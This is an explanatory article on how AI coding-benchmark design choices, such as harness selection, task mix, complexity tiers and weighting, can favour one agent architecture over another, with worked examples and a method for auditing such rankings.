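# How benchmark design can favour one AI architecture over another, and how to detect it

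## How a benchmark produces a ranking, and when its design is biased

An AI benchmark is a set of test tasks and a rule for scoring the results, used mainly to compare AI systems. Coding benchmarks consist of programming tasks, such as fixing a bug in an existing project or answering questions about a large codebase. The results appear on public leaderboards. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, points out that AI laboratories use these scores to promote new models and that companies use them to decide which tools to buy.

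Systems on the same leaderboard can have different architectures. Some are a single AI agent, a program in which a language model chooses and carries out its own steps. Some split the job among a team of agents, and others are websites that turn a written description into a running application. The benchmark's designers decide which tasks to include, how many are hard, how long a system may work and how to average the results. Any of these decisions may favour one architecture over another, so together they can determine much of the ranking before anyone runs a system. Whether that is bias depends on what people claim the ranking shows.

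### What a leaderboard compares

A *model* is the trained language model without the software around it, such as OpenAI's GPT-5.5. By itself it can only take in and produce text. A *harness* is the software that gives the model its tools, manages its context (the text it can see at one time), retries after failures and decides when to stop. OpenAI's Codex CLI and Anthropic's Claude Code are harnesses. Many papers say "scaffold" instead, and *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Golev, 2026) uses both words for the same thing. *Architectural Design Decisions in AI Agent Harnesses* (Wei, 2026), a study of 70 agent projects, treats "harness" as a loose working label because the projects' developers variously call them frameworks, runtimes or platforms.

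A *system* is one model running in one harness, such as GPT-5.5 in Codex CLI. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* explains that evaluating "an agent" means evaluating the harness and the model together. The same model can score differently in another harness. A *platform* is a system sold as one product with hosting, a database and other built-in services. An example is Bolt, an app builder that runs in the browser. According to Anthropic, Bolt's developers grade the code and also use browser agents to test the finished apps.

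*Architecture* here means how a system is organised, though when applied to a model the word refers to the design of its neural network. Rombaut (2026), in *Inside the Scaffold*, read the source code of 13 open-source coding agents and found control schemes ranging from Agentless's fixed pipeline with no feedback loop to Moatless Tools' search through a tree of possible solutions. Seven of the 13 mainly use a plain loop in which the model reasons, acts, reads the result and repeats. The number of agents is also part of the architecture. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a benchmark of command-line tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 88.8 in its ordinary version and 91.9 in a mode that hands parts of the work to subagents, according to OpenAI's own figures, reported in R&D World's *Agentic coding benchmark* (2026).

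### From task pool to rank

The Coding Agent Index is a good example of how a benchmark produces a ranking, because the testing firm behind it, Artificial Analysis, publishes nearly every step. The November 2026 version has a *task pool* of 322 tasks from three benchmarks, according to the firm's *Coding Agent Index Methodology*. The pool contains 132 changes to real open-source projects, 66 command-line jobs and 124 questions about how a project's code behaves. Each group is a *task type*, a set of tasks that make the same kind of demand.

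Each task in Terminal-Bench, which supplies the command-line jobs, has four parts, according to *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026): a written instruction, a container (a sealed-off software environment in which the agent works), a suite of automatic tests, and a reference solution that shows one valid approach.

Designers often sort the pool into *complexity tiers*, bands of tasks that they label as equally hard. *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026) describes easy, medium and hard levels for the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0. FrontierCode, the source of the 132 project changes, began with nested tiers. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a full set of 150 tasks, with the hardest 100 in "Main" and the hardest 50 in "Diamond". Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scored 51.8% on the full set, 34.3%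 on Main and 13.4% on Diamond, so its headline score differed almost fourfold depending on the tier chosen.

A ranking also depends on the harness and the limits. Each row of the Coding Agent Index is an agent variant, meaning a model in a particular harness with particular settings. The firm gives every variant three attempts at each task. An attempt that crashes or exceeds the time limit scores zero, even if it was close to a working answer.

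A *scoring rule* defines success on one task. The index has a separate rule for each task type. A command-line job passes or fails on its test suite. An answer to a question about code passes only if it meets every criterion on a list. A project change scores zero if it fails any check that the designers marked as blocking, and between 70% and 100% if it passes them all.

The *aggregation rule* comes last and combines the task scores into the number that decides the rank. Artificial Analysis averages the three attempts at each task, averages across the tasks of each type, and then gives each of the three types a third of the index. Because the types differ in size, their tasks have different weights. One command-line job counts for 1/3 × 1/66 of the index, or about 0.5%, while one project change counts for 1/3 × 1/132, half as much. Command-line jobs make up a fifth of the tasks but a third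 of the index. A plain average over all 322 tasks would be just as easy to defend, and would favour systems that specialise in command-line work less.

These choices also change over time. Between May and November 2026, Artificial Analysis published eight versions of the index and switched its benchmark for code changes from SWE-Bench-Pro-Hard-AA to DeepSWE and then to FrontierCode. Such revisions are not improper, since old tasks become too easy and graders turn out to have faults, but someone has to decide on each one. In *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues reviewed about 110 publications on the weaknesses of benchmarks and found support for the view that no benchmark is neutral, because every benchmark mixes technical decisions with value judgements.

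Before any averaging, the results form an *outcome matrix*, a table with one row for each system and one column for each task. Each cell records what happened, such as two passes in three attempts. Most of the checks in an audit need this table because averages don't show which tasks each system solved. Two systems that each solve 60 of 100 tasks may have solved the same 60, or may have as few as 20 in common. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) notes that every benchmark run already generates such data and argues that evaluators should release it in a common format.

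Public benchmark results still have large gaps. *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses* (2026) describes a community store of task-level results covering 36 benchmarks and 165 models. Only 15% of the possible pairings of model and benchmark have results, and 59% of model pairs have no benchmark in common. An auditor will often lack the results needed to work out how two systems would compare on a different mix of tasks.

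### Noise, real advantage and design bias

When one system scores three points above another, part of the gap may be *random noise*. A language model's output varies between runs, so a system can pass a task on one run and fail it on the next. A different sample of similar tasks would also have changed the score. On the Terminal-Bench 2.1 leaderboard, GPT-5.5 in Codex CLI stood first with 83.4% and Claude Fable 5 in Claude Code second with 83.1%, with error margins of 2.2 and 2.0 points. The 0.3-point gap is too small relative to those margins to show which system is better. More runs and more tasks would narrow the margins, but many evaluators don't even repeat their runs. Eriksson and colleagues cite an analysis of 24 leading language-model benchmarks in which no more than ten reported repeated evaluations or statistical significance.

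The gap may also reflect a real advantage. For example, a team of agents may do better on large jobs because each member can concentrate on one part. If the benchmark is meant to represent large jobs, the team's higher score is correct. The same question arose in school testing long before AI. The National Research Council's *Tests as Measurements* (1999), a chapter on high-stakes school exams, holds that unequal results among groups do not in themselves make a test unfair, since they may reflect a real difference.

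*Design bias* is an advantage that one architecture gets from a design choice rather than from the quality the ranking is meant to measure. It resembles test bias in psychology, with architectures in place of groups of people. Newsom (2025), in course notes on psychological measurement, describes bias as something that systematically raises or lowers scores, so that groups equal in the trait appear to differ.

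The National Research Council describes two ways a test can go wrong, and both apply to benchmarks. A test can leave out important parts of what it should measure, as when a benchmark for "software development" contains no task with a user interface. It can also measure things it isn't meant to. Anthropic reports from an audit of Terminal-Bench that if a task asks for a script without naming a file path, but the tests expect a particular path, an agent can fail even if its script works. If one harness saved files at that path by default, the flaw would give every system using that harness an advantage.

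Rerunning the benchmark reduces the effect of noise but not of bias. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) notes that a benchmark can keep reproducing the same score while systematically leaving out part of its target. Telling design bias from a real advantage is harder, because both produce stable gaps in the same direction. Newsom's definition assumes groups that are equal in the underlying trait, and nobody has an independent measure of how good a coding system is. An auditor therefore has to compare the benchmark's design with the claim it is used to support.

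### Why bias needs a claim

The same benchmark can be fair or unfair depending on how its results are described. If all the tasks take place in a terminal, the scores may be a fair ranking of terminal tools. Published as a ranking of "AI coding tools", the same scores are unfair to app builders, whose customers never open a terminal and are paying partly for hosting and a database.

In *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research nonprofit, runs every model in Terminus-2, a harness that works only through the command line. This keeps differences between developers' own harnesses from affecting the comparison. It is a sensible control for claims about models, but the results cannot support claims about the products developers sell or about architecture, because the organisation of the system never varies. *Architectural Design, Not Only Model Intelligence,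 Governs Multi-Agent LLM Performance* (2026) expresses the same reservation about several well-known agent benchmarks that hold the framework fixed.

Even a claim limited to one kind of work needs checking. *TerminalWorld* (2026) argues that the tasks in existing terminal benchmarks often differ from what developers do, so a high score may be weak evidence of ability at routine terminal work.

In *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025) use the formula M(F) ∧ A → I to express that measurements M on a set of models F support an inference I only together with further assumptions A. On this view, validity belongs to the interpretation of a score, not to the benchmark. They recommend four steps: define the intended inference, state the conditions under which it would hold, gather evidence for and against those conditions, and narrow the inference to what the evidence supports.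 Their case studies concern prediction tasks such as image classification, not agents, but none of the four steps requires a prediction task. The last step also means that an auditor who finds a mismatch need not discard the benchmark, since giving it a more modest title is sometimes enough.

Benchmarks often come with no stated claim for an auditor to start from. Only 53.4% of the benchmarks reviewed in *Measuring what Matters* (2025) came with a justification of why they are a valid measure of an important phenomenon. For the rest, an auditor has to reconstruct the claim from the benchmark's name, its announcement and how buyers use the results.

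### An example with three systems

This example uses an invented benchmark with three complexity tiers. System A is a single agent, system B is a team of agents, and system C is an app builder. The table gives the percentage of tasks each system solves. For now, we ignore noise and treat these percentages as exact.

| System | Simple | Medium | Complex |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A (single agent) | 90 | 60 | 30 |
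| B (team of agents) | 80 | 62 | 45 |
| C (app builder) | 95 | 55 | 15 |

The designers multiply each tier's percentage by a weight and add the results to get one number per system. With weights of 50% for simple tasks, 30% for medium and 20% for complex, A's total is 0.5 × 90 + 0.3 × 60 + 0.2 × 30 = 69.0. Other designers might weight the tiers equally, or put 70% on simple tasks because most requests are simple.

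| Weights (simple/medium/complex) | A | B | C | Winner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50/30/20 | 69.0 | 67.6 | 67.0 | A |
| Equal thirds | 60.0 | 62.3 | 55.0 | B |
| 70/20/10 | 78.0 | 72.9 | 79.0 | C |

Each system ranks first once, even though the runs are the same. A *ranking reversal* occurs when a design choice makes two systems swap order.

A reversal does not prove bias. For a company whose requests are 70% simple, 20% medium and 10% complex, C's win reflects a real advantage. But if the publisher announces "the best AI coding tool" and gives no reason for choosing 70/20/10, C ranks first because of weights that have not been justified. The California State Personnel Board's *Summary of the Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* (2003) records a rule for this situation in educational testing, that whoever gives test items different weights should document the rationale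 and the process behind them. Equal weights need a reason too, because they imply that complex jobs matter as much as simple ones.

A similar effect appears in real data. In *Harness or Model?*, Arjmandi (2026) ran Claude Opus 4.8 on the same 80 tasks in two harnesses, one from the model's developer, Anthropic, and a neutral one called deepagents. The overall scores were close, at 48.8% for Anthropic's harness and 50.0% for deepagents. However, Anthropic's harness trailed by 9.0 points on the 61 tasks from code repositories and led by 23.7 points on the 19 from programming contests. If the two groups had counted equally, it would have led by about 7 points overall. Arjmandi chose the split after seeing the data and asks for a new study to confirm it, so the figures are weak evidence about the harnesses themselves, but they show how much a near-tie can depend on the number of tasks of each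 type.

An auditor first states what the ranking compares and what its publisher claims it shows. The auditor then reviews the design choices in roughly the order the designers made them: the task types, how they selected tasks, the complexity tiers, the interfaces and limits, the points for particular features, and the scoring and averaging rules. After listing the doubtful choices, the auditor recomputes the ranking under other defensible ones, checks whether the remaining gaps are larger than noise, and uses the outcome matrix to find the individual tasks responsible for them.

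## Deciding what is compared: model, harness or whole platform

An auditor should start from a claim that fits in one written sentence. In the three-system example, suppose A and B run the same model and C, the app builder, runs a different one. B's 15-point lead over A on complex tasks is evidence that a team of agents handles such tasks better than a single agent. C does worst on them, but it differs from A in its model, its harness and everything else its vendor includes, so we can't tell from the table whether C's model is weaker.

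A claim can be about a model ("model X is better at programming than model Y"), a system ("GPT-5.5 in Codex CLI solves more command-line jobs than Claude Fable 5 in Claude Code") or a whole platform. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Necessity of a Unified Framework for LLM Agentic Capabilities Evaluation*, distinguish between which model contributes more in a fixed harness and which product performs best from end to end. A claim about architecture, such as "teams beat single agents", is a system claim that also requires the model to stay the same while the organisation around it changes.

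The same score can support one of these claims and mislead on another. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Morph's leaderboard for SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of large changes to real code projects. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.9% of the tasks in SEAL, a standard harness, and 55.4% in Claude Code. The 55.4% is the relevant score for a company considering Opus 4.5 in Claude Code, but it is useful for comparing models only if the rival models also ran in Claude Code. Changing the harness raised Opus 4.5's score by 9.5 points, almost twice the 4.9-point range among the six leading models in SEAL (41.0% to 45.9%).

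### How a fixed harness can favour one model

Running every model in one harness removes that confusion, but the comparison still isn't neutral, because developers train models with particular tools and message formats. Gorinova, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that a harness can suit one model better than another before either begins to reason about the task.

Zhu and colleagues describe how the handling of tool calls can skew a comparison between models. Some models send their tool calls through a structured interface that their provider runs, while others write them as text that the harness has to interpret. If that text contains a stray comma, a strict harness counts the call as failed, while a lenient one repairs it. A benchmark with a strict harness therefore favours models trained on exactly that format, even when the other models chose the right action.

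The interface used to reach a model can also affect its score. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs many benchmarks, reports that the developer MiniMax found a 23-point difference on the agent benchmark τ-bench between its own interface and the standard one that most providers support. An evaluator who sends every request through the standard interface may therefore badly handicap one model while treating them all identically.

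A fixed harness can also hide differences between models by doing the work for them. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026) audited ComtradeBench, a benchmark in which an agent downloads trade records page by page from an unreliable service, removes duplicates and submits a clean set. The original harness handled the retries, paging, duplicates and submission. Kimi and Claude both averaged 97.5 points, and a script with no language model scored 96.8. The researchers then left those decisions to the models and checked the submitted records against the correct ones. Eight models that had been indistinguishable ranged from 0 to 0.974 on a scale from 0 to 1, although the two at zero had failed to submit any usable records.

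Their general condition is useful to auditors. The harness must let the model make the decisions that the benchmark claims to measure. If it doesn't, the designers can either return those decisions to the model or relabel the score as a system score.

### Studies that found large gaps

Epoch AI found that changing only the harness shifted GPT-5's score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 bug-fixing tasks, by up to 11 points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15. It concluded that the harness affected scores more than any other choice in setting up the benchmark, especially for weaker models.

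Some published gaps are even larger. Zhang, Xu and colleagues cite results from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which runs the same models in several harnesses on a reduced version of SWE-bench Verified. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 68% of the tasks in SWE-agent, a harness for coding, and 34% in a generalist harness. GPT-5 solved 46% and 12%, respectively.

Gorinova and colleagues list nine Terminal-Bench leaderboard entries that all use Claude Opus 4.6. The scores range from 58.0% with Claude Code, a harness made by the model's own developer, to 79.8% with another harness, ForgeCode. So it isn't safe to assume that a model does best in its maker's harness.

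These nine entries are not a controlled experiment. Nine organisations built the harnesses, and each had a reason to want a high score. Gorinova and colleagues also warn that leaderboards often omit the effort setting, which controls how much computation a model spends on an answer, so different settings may explain some of the 21.8-point gap between the best and worst scores. Such a gap also tends to grow as more harnesses are added. The middle five of the nine scores are within 8.2 points of each other.

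### Studies that found small gaps

Vats and Golev (July 2026) ran a controlled comparison of three open-source harnesses, Goose, OpenCode and OpenHands-SDK. They tested each harness with two models, Qwen 3.6 Plus and MiniMax M2.5, on 50 tasks from Terminal-Bench Pro, an extended version of Terminal-Bench. The harnesses solved 48%, 50% and 50% of the tasks with Qwen, and 38%, 46% and 46% with MiniMax.

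OpenCode used about 1.15 million tokens (the units of text that models process and providers bill for) per solved task with Qwen, while Goose used about 28,000. With MiniMax the ratio was again about 40 to 1. Some of this gap may come from differences in how the harnesses count tokens, which Vats and Golev name as one likely cause, since they used the totals that each harness reported. Even so, ranking by token use would separate systems that have about the same success rate.

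The study is too small to show that harnesses hardly affect success, even though the gaps were only 0 to 8 points. With 50 tasks, 8 points is four tasks, and the 95% interval for that gap runs from 0 to 18 points, so the study can't rule out an effect as large as the ones Epoch AI reported. Vats and Golev also gave all three harnesses nearly the same system prompt (the standing instructions to the model) and the same written playbook. This made the experiment cleaner but removed one of the ways harnesses normally differ.

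Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) used many more tasks in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, a repaired version of SWE-bench Pro published in October 2026. They ran three models with downloadable weights on all 642 tasks in three harnesses. The simplest harness, mini-swe-agent, offers only a command line and stops any command that runs longer than 30 seconds. Pi and OpenCode add tools for reading, searching and editing files. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved, with the number solved out of the 51 hardest in brackets.

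| Model | mini-swe-agent | Pi | OpenCode |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6% (43) | 96.6% (44) | 96.4% (44) |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5% (45) | 96.0% (41) | 97.7% (45) |
| Inkling | 89.9% (29) | 84.1% (21) | 91.6% (32) |

Across all these runs, the choice of harness explained 0.3% of the variance in whether an attempt succeeded, and the choice of model explained 2.7%. Most of the variance came from differences between tasks and from chance variation between attempts. Even so, Kimi K3 beat Inkling by between 6 and 12 points in every harness, so a factor can explain a tiny share of the variance and still determine which entry ranks first on a leaderboard.

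The benchmark was also nearly too easy for two of the models. GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 solved about 96% of the tasks or more in every harness, so a better harness could add little. Inkling had more room to improve, and its results differed by 7.5 points between Pi and OpenCode. On the 51 hardest tasks in the same study that produced the 0.3% figure, Inkling solved 41% in Pi and 63% in OpenCode, a gap of about 22 points, as wide as the one on Terminal-Bench. These figures are rough because they come from one attempt at each task, and the designers picked the 51 tasks partly because models failed on them.

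So the two groups of studies conflict less than they appear to from their headline numbers. The small gaps come from comparisons of general-purpose open-source harnesses, and in Dan and colleagues' case mostly from models near the top of the scale. The large gaps come from comparisons between very different harnesses, such as a standard harness and a commercial product, on tasks that the models often failed. Nobody has varied all these factors in one experiment, so it's hard to say which matters most. From this evidence, I think an auditor should expect the harness to matter when the tasks are hard for the model, and should not apply a figure from one benchmark to another.

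### A rerun with nothing changed

A small experiment in the *Double Measurement Confound* paper shows how easily chance variation can be mistaken for a harness effect. It tested three models on τ-bench, in which an agent serves simulated customers, using each of the four harnesses that come with the benchmark. Each combination of model and harness attempted the same 15 retail tasks once, and its score is the share it solved.

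| Harness | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4o |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| tool-calling | 0.733 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| few-shot | 0.733 | 0.533 | 0.600 |
| act | 0.667 | 0.600 | 0.667 |
| react | 0.533 | 0.467 | 0.400 |

The ranking appears to depend on the harness. GPT-4o ties with Sonnet for first place in "act" but comes last in "react", and its score differs between harnesses by as much as 0.267, or four tasks.

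The researchers then repeated one cell, Sonnet in the tool-calling harness, with the same configuration. The score rose from 0.733 to 0.867 because two of the 15 tasks went from failure to success, while the other results stayed the same. GPT-4o's move from joint first to last is therefore weak evidence, since the models differed by only one or two tasks. None of the paper's tests comparing a model's best and worst harnesses reached statistical significance. The most believable pattern in the table is that "react" was the worst harness for all three models, because it doesn't rest on a single cell.

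Zhang, Motaali and colleagues are open about this and present the matrix as an estimate. They note that the harness explained more of the variance than the model did, the reverse of what Dan and colleagues found. I wouldn't put much weight on that result, because it rests on 15 tasks with one attempt each.

### ARC-AGI-3 in two harnesses

The best-known dispute about harnesses concerns ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of puzzle games without instructions. A model has to work out the rules by playing, and its score depends on how many actions it takes compared with human testers.

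In July 2026, OpenAI was puzzled by its model GPT-5.6 Sol's low score on ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) traces much of the problem to the official harness. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time, and it dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI trains its models to keep their reasoning and to continue from a summary when a conversation gets too long. With both features switched on, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text.

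ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, replied that its official scores use a standard approach without provider-specific settings so that comparisons are fair, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. By September it was publishing results from two harnesses. In the Standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it writes for itself. The Provider Adapter harness keeps the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives best scores of 62.7% in the Standard harness and 99.9% with the adapter. At the "low" effort setting, the scores were 17.5% and 98.0%.

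The 99.9% score needed both the stronger model and the adapter, so The Next Web's headline, *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, goes too far. OpenAI's July test also kept GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning and condensed its history, but that model reached only 38.3%, though on a different set of games.

Two newer models allowed a more interesting comparison in November 2026. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes detailed reviews of new models, gives the Standard results in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* and *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, and ARC Prize's *Results* gives the higher figures.

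| Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 97.72% |

*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) confirms that Astra scored 100% with a provider adapter. Fable's 97.72% presumably came from one too, since ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* describes only two harnesses, Standard and the provider adapter, and Fable scored 79% with Standard.

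Astra's 100% and Fable's 79% can't be used to compare the models, because the scores come from different harnesses. Comparisons within each column are fair in a limited sense. Fable leads by 8.7 points in the Standard harness, but Astra leads by 2.3 with the adapter, which raised Astra's score by about 30 points and Fable's by about 19. I'd be cautious about Astra's small lead, because both models are close to the maximum and the published scores come without error margins. The adapter also uses each provider's own features, so the two models did not run under identical conditions even when both used it.

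Which column is the "true" score depends on the claim being tested. The Standard harness tests whether a model can learn a new game using only its own notes, while the adapter is the better test of how well the model plays with the memory features its customers normally use.

### One standard harness, or each system in its best

The argument for a standard harness is that experiments should change one thing at a time. Zhu and colleagues compare it to a wind tunnel, where engineers test different wings at the same air density, temperature and speed, and accept that the conditions differ from real flight. Testers of graphics processors likewise use one reference machine and refuse to compare scores from different ones. A standard harness also makes it harder to improve a model's rank through tuning. Epoch AI warns that customising the harness for each model risks optimising for the benchmark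 itself, and it considers a standard one such as mini-SWE-agent usually sufficient for comparing models. For its own benchmark, ARC Prize also argues that a future general intelligence should be able to solve the games under minimal conditions.

The wind-tunnel comparison is imperfect because developers train models to work with particular tools and memory features, whereas nobody designs a wing for one particular tunnel. Zhang, Xu and colleagues accept a fixed harness as a valid method but say the resulting ranking holds only for that harness.

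Supporters of adapted harnesses argue that benchmarks should test models the way people use them. OpenAI argues that an evaluation should match ChatGPT and Codex, where its models keep their reasoning. A harness that discards this reasoning tests a configuration that few customers would choose, and a low score may lead people to underestimate the model's abilities. For the same reason, Epoch AI recommends using leading products such as Claude Code when the aim is to find the limit of current capabilities. The adapted harness was also cheaper on ARC-AGI-3, where GPT-6 Astra's run at maximum effort cost $17,332 with the adapter and $26,098 without it.

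A ranking of systems in their best harnesses partly measures how much effort went into tuning each one. OpenAI looked for better settings after seeing a score it considered too low. A small developer may have nobody to do that work, and a developer whose model already scores well has less reason to look. Measuring tuning effort is acceptable in a ranking of products, because customers benefit from the tuning, but it is design bias in a ranking of models.

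Zhang, Xu and colleagues propose avoiding the choice by running every model in every harness and reporting how often the order of the models changes. The number of runs grows quickly. Dan and colleagues needed 5,778 runs to test three models in three harnesses on 642 tasks, with only one attempt per task. For most benchmarks, two well-chosen harnesses, clearly labelled as they are on ARC-AGI-3, are a reasonable compromise.

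### Choosing by claim

The rule I would use is to vary the thing that the claim names and keep everything else the same.

To support a claim about models, the evaluator should test every model in the same harness with the same limits, and check that the harness leaves the relevant decisions to the model. The evaluator should then repeat at least part of the benchmark in a second harness with a different design. If the models' ranking changes by more than chance would explain, the publisher should name the harness in the title and drop the general claim about models.

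Testing a claim about architecture means keeping the model fixed and changing the harness. Inkling's results show why this comparison should be repeated with more than one model. An auditor who had tested only GLM-5.3 would have concluded that the choice between Pi and OpenCode made no difference.

When a claim is about systems, each developer may use its recommended harness, provided that every system works under the same published cap on time or cost. Each row of the ranking should list the model, the harness version and the effort setting, and nobody should attribute the winner's lead to its model alone.

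To test a claim about a whole platform, the evaluator should use the product as sold, without replacing any of its parts, and include tasks that need its hosting and database. Comparing System C with A and B would be fair only if A and B also had to deliver a running application and their costs included any outside hosting.

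## Checking which task types are included

A claim such as "teams of agents beat single agents" can be true for one type of task and false for another. In that case, a benchmark's designers decide much of the ranking when they choose how many tasks of each type to include. An auditor should therefore examine the mix of types before the individual tasks.

### One agent against four kinds of team

In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of agent team on six benchmarks. They used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. One model was no longer available for the last two benchmarks, which left 260 combinations of model, architecture and benchmark.

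Each team had three working agents. In an independent team, the agents worked separately and the system joined their answers without checking them. In a decentralised team, they debated for three rounds. A centralised team had a fourth agent, the orchestrator, which handed out the work, checked the results and combined them. A hybrid team had an orchestrator and also let the workers message each other.

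All five architectures had the same tools and task instructions, and each averaged about 4,800 reasoning tokens per attempt. They were less closely matched on turns, with the single agent taking about 7 per task and the centralised team about 28. The table shows the average percentage of tasks that the single agent and the centralised team each solved.

| Benchmark | Kind of task | Single agent | Centralised team | Relative change |
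| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Finance Agent | Questions for a junior financial analyst | 34.9 | 63.1 | +80.8% |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Research across many web pages | 31.8 | 31.9 | +0.2% |
| Workbench | Office tasks with 16 tools | 62.9 | 62.1 | −1.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Mainly bug fixes | 52.2 | 50.6 | −3.1% |
| Terminal-Bench | Command-line jobs | 34.4 | 27.8 | −19.2% |
| Plancraft | Crafting items in the game Minecraft | 56.8 | 28.2 | −50.3% |

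All four teams beat the single agent on Finance Agent, by 57% to 81%, and lost to it on Plancraft, by 39% to 70%. They also lost on SWE-bench Verified, but only by 2% to 15%. Results were mixed on Terminal-Bench, where the independent team beat the single agent by 1.7%. The decentralised team did best on BrowseComp-Plus and Workbench, beating the single agent by 9.2% and 5.6%.

If a publisher combined the six benchmarks into one ranking with equal weights, the single agent would beat the centralised team by 45.5% to 43.9%. Leaving out Plancraft, which tests crafting in Minecraft, would reverse the order, and the team would win by 47.1% to 43.2%.

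### Why the task type matters

Kim and colleagues looked at records of individual runs to explain the contrast between Finance Agent and Plancraft. In Plancraft, a single agent made a diorite wall in three turns by looking up the recipe, moving the diorite to the crafting grid and crafting the wall. A centralised team split the same job among three agents. One researched the recipe, although looking it up is instantaneous, another checked the inventory, which every agent could already see, and the third did the crafting. The team used much of its budget on messages, although the job had no parts worth dividing.

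The financial questions were different because agents could work on separate parts without waiting for each other's results. A single agent studying a merger searched the news, then the company's official filings, then other leads one at a time, and did not search widely enough. In the centralised team, one agent took the news and regulation, another the filings and a third the effects on the business, and the orchestrator combined their findings.

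Difficulty alone does not explain the contrast, because Finance Agent and Plancraft have similar scores (0.407 and 0.419) on the researchers' complexity scale of 0 to 1. But an auditor shouldn't use that scale to label tasks, because it is partly based on how badly teams did on each benchmark, and any label that includes the outcome will appear to predict it.

Kim and colleagues also argue that coordination hurts performance more when a task involves many tools, because agents sharing a fixed budget each have less left for using the tools properly. The evidence for this is weaker. The decentralised team did better than a single agent on Workbench, which has 16 tools, while the centralised team did 19% worse than a single agent on Terminal-Bench, which has two. The effect was statistically significant at first (p = 0.002), but not after the analysis accounted for similarity between results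 from the same benchmark (p = 0.205). The number of tools is worth recording, but a high number is not enough reason to assume that a benchmark favours a single agent.

### The 45% rule

Teams also seemed to help less where a single agent already did well. Kim and colleagues fitted an equation that predicts a system's score from its model, its tools, its number of agents and several measures of coordination. In that equation, the effect of adding agents is proportional to

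0.040 − 0.236 × z,

where z is the single agent's score, measured in standard deviations above the average. The effect is zero at z = 0.040 / 0.236 ≈ 0.17, which corresponds to a single-agent score of about 45%. Below that point extra agents should help, and above it they should hurt. The intuition is that coordination still costs something when there are few failures left for a team to fix.

The crossing point could lie well away from 45%, because the 0.040 in the formula has a 95% interval from −0.074 to 0.155. The 0.236 term also loses statistical significance when the analysis allows for similarity within benchmarks (p rises from 0.004 to 0.105).

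The full equation has a cross-validated R² of 0.373, so it explains about 37% of the variation in scores not used to fit it. A simpler version with only the model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents reaches 0.360, so the detailed measures of coordination add very little. The full equation is better at choosing between architectures, and it identified the best one for 87% of held-out configurations. But when the researchers tested it with three newer models on BrowseComp-Plus, it wrongly predicted each time that the hybrid team would be the best.

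The researchers also used only 20 tasks from each of two of the six benchmarks. For SWE-bench Verified they drew the tasks at random from 500, and for Terminal-Bench they took the first 20 of 86. The margin of error on these benchmarks is about 20 points for one model in one architecture, so the averages over eight models are more reliable than any single comparison.

The models date from 2025, and newer ones score far above 45% on many of the same kinds of task. GPT-5.6 Sol scored about 3 points higher on Terminal-Bench 2.1 with subagents than in its ordinary mode. Extra computation may explain the gain, but the gain is still a reason not to assume that teams stop helping above 45%.

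### A test with customers

In October 2026, Yang and Shi tested the rule on a kind of task that the original study left out, in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* In τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, an agent helps a simulated customer of an airline, a shop or a phone company while following a written policy. Yang and Shi compared the benchmark's standard single agent with a centralised team built from the same model, in which an orchestrator talked to the customer, a second agent used the database and a third advised on the policy. They published their plan in advance and ran about 7,950 conversations.

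The team did worse in 12 of the 13 pairings of model and business that passed the checks for technical faults, and tied in the other. In the main analysis, it did 28 points worse on average.

The 45% rule predicted the direction correctly in 10 of the 12 clear cases. The single agent scored above 45% in all ten, so always predicting that it would beat the team would have been just as accurate in those cases. In the other two, the single agent scored below 45% and the rule predicted that a team would do better, but the team scored 19.3% against the single agent's 32.7%, and 12.0% against 34.0%.

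The team's token limit was roughly four times what a fairly long single-agent conversation used. When Yang and Shi removed the limit, the team matched the single agent in one of the two cases, using 5.5 times as many tokens, and still lost by 10 points in the other.

Part of the loss may come from how Yang and Shi built the team. The orchestrator never saw the definitions of the database tools, and when it ordered a change to a record, the database agent carried out the order exactly as written only a quarter of the time. A fix raised that share to 72% in a small trial, but they did not rerun the experiment with it. They also tested only one kind of team. The result was not completely uniform, since the team gained 10 points in the pairing closest to 45% when a different model played the customer.

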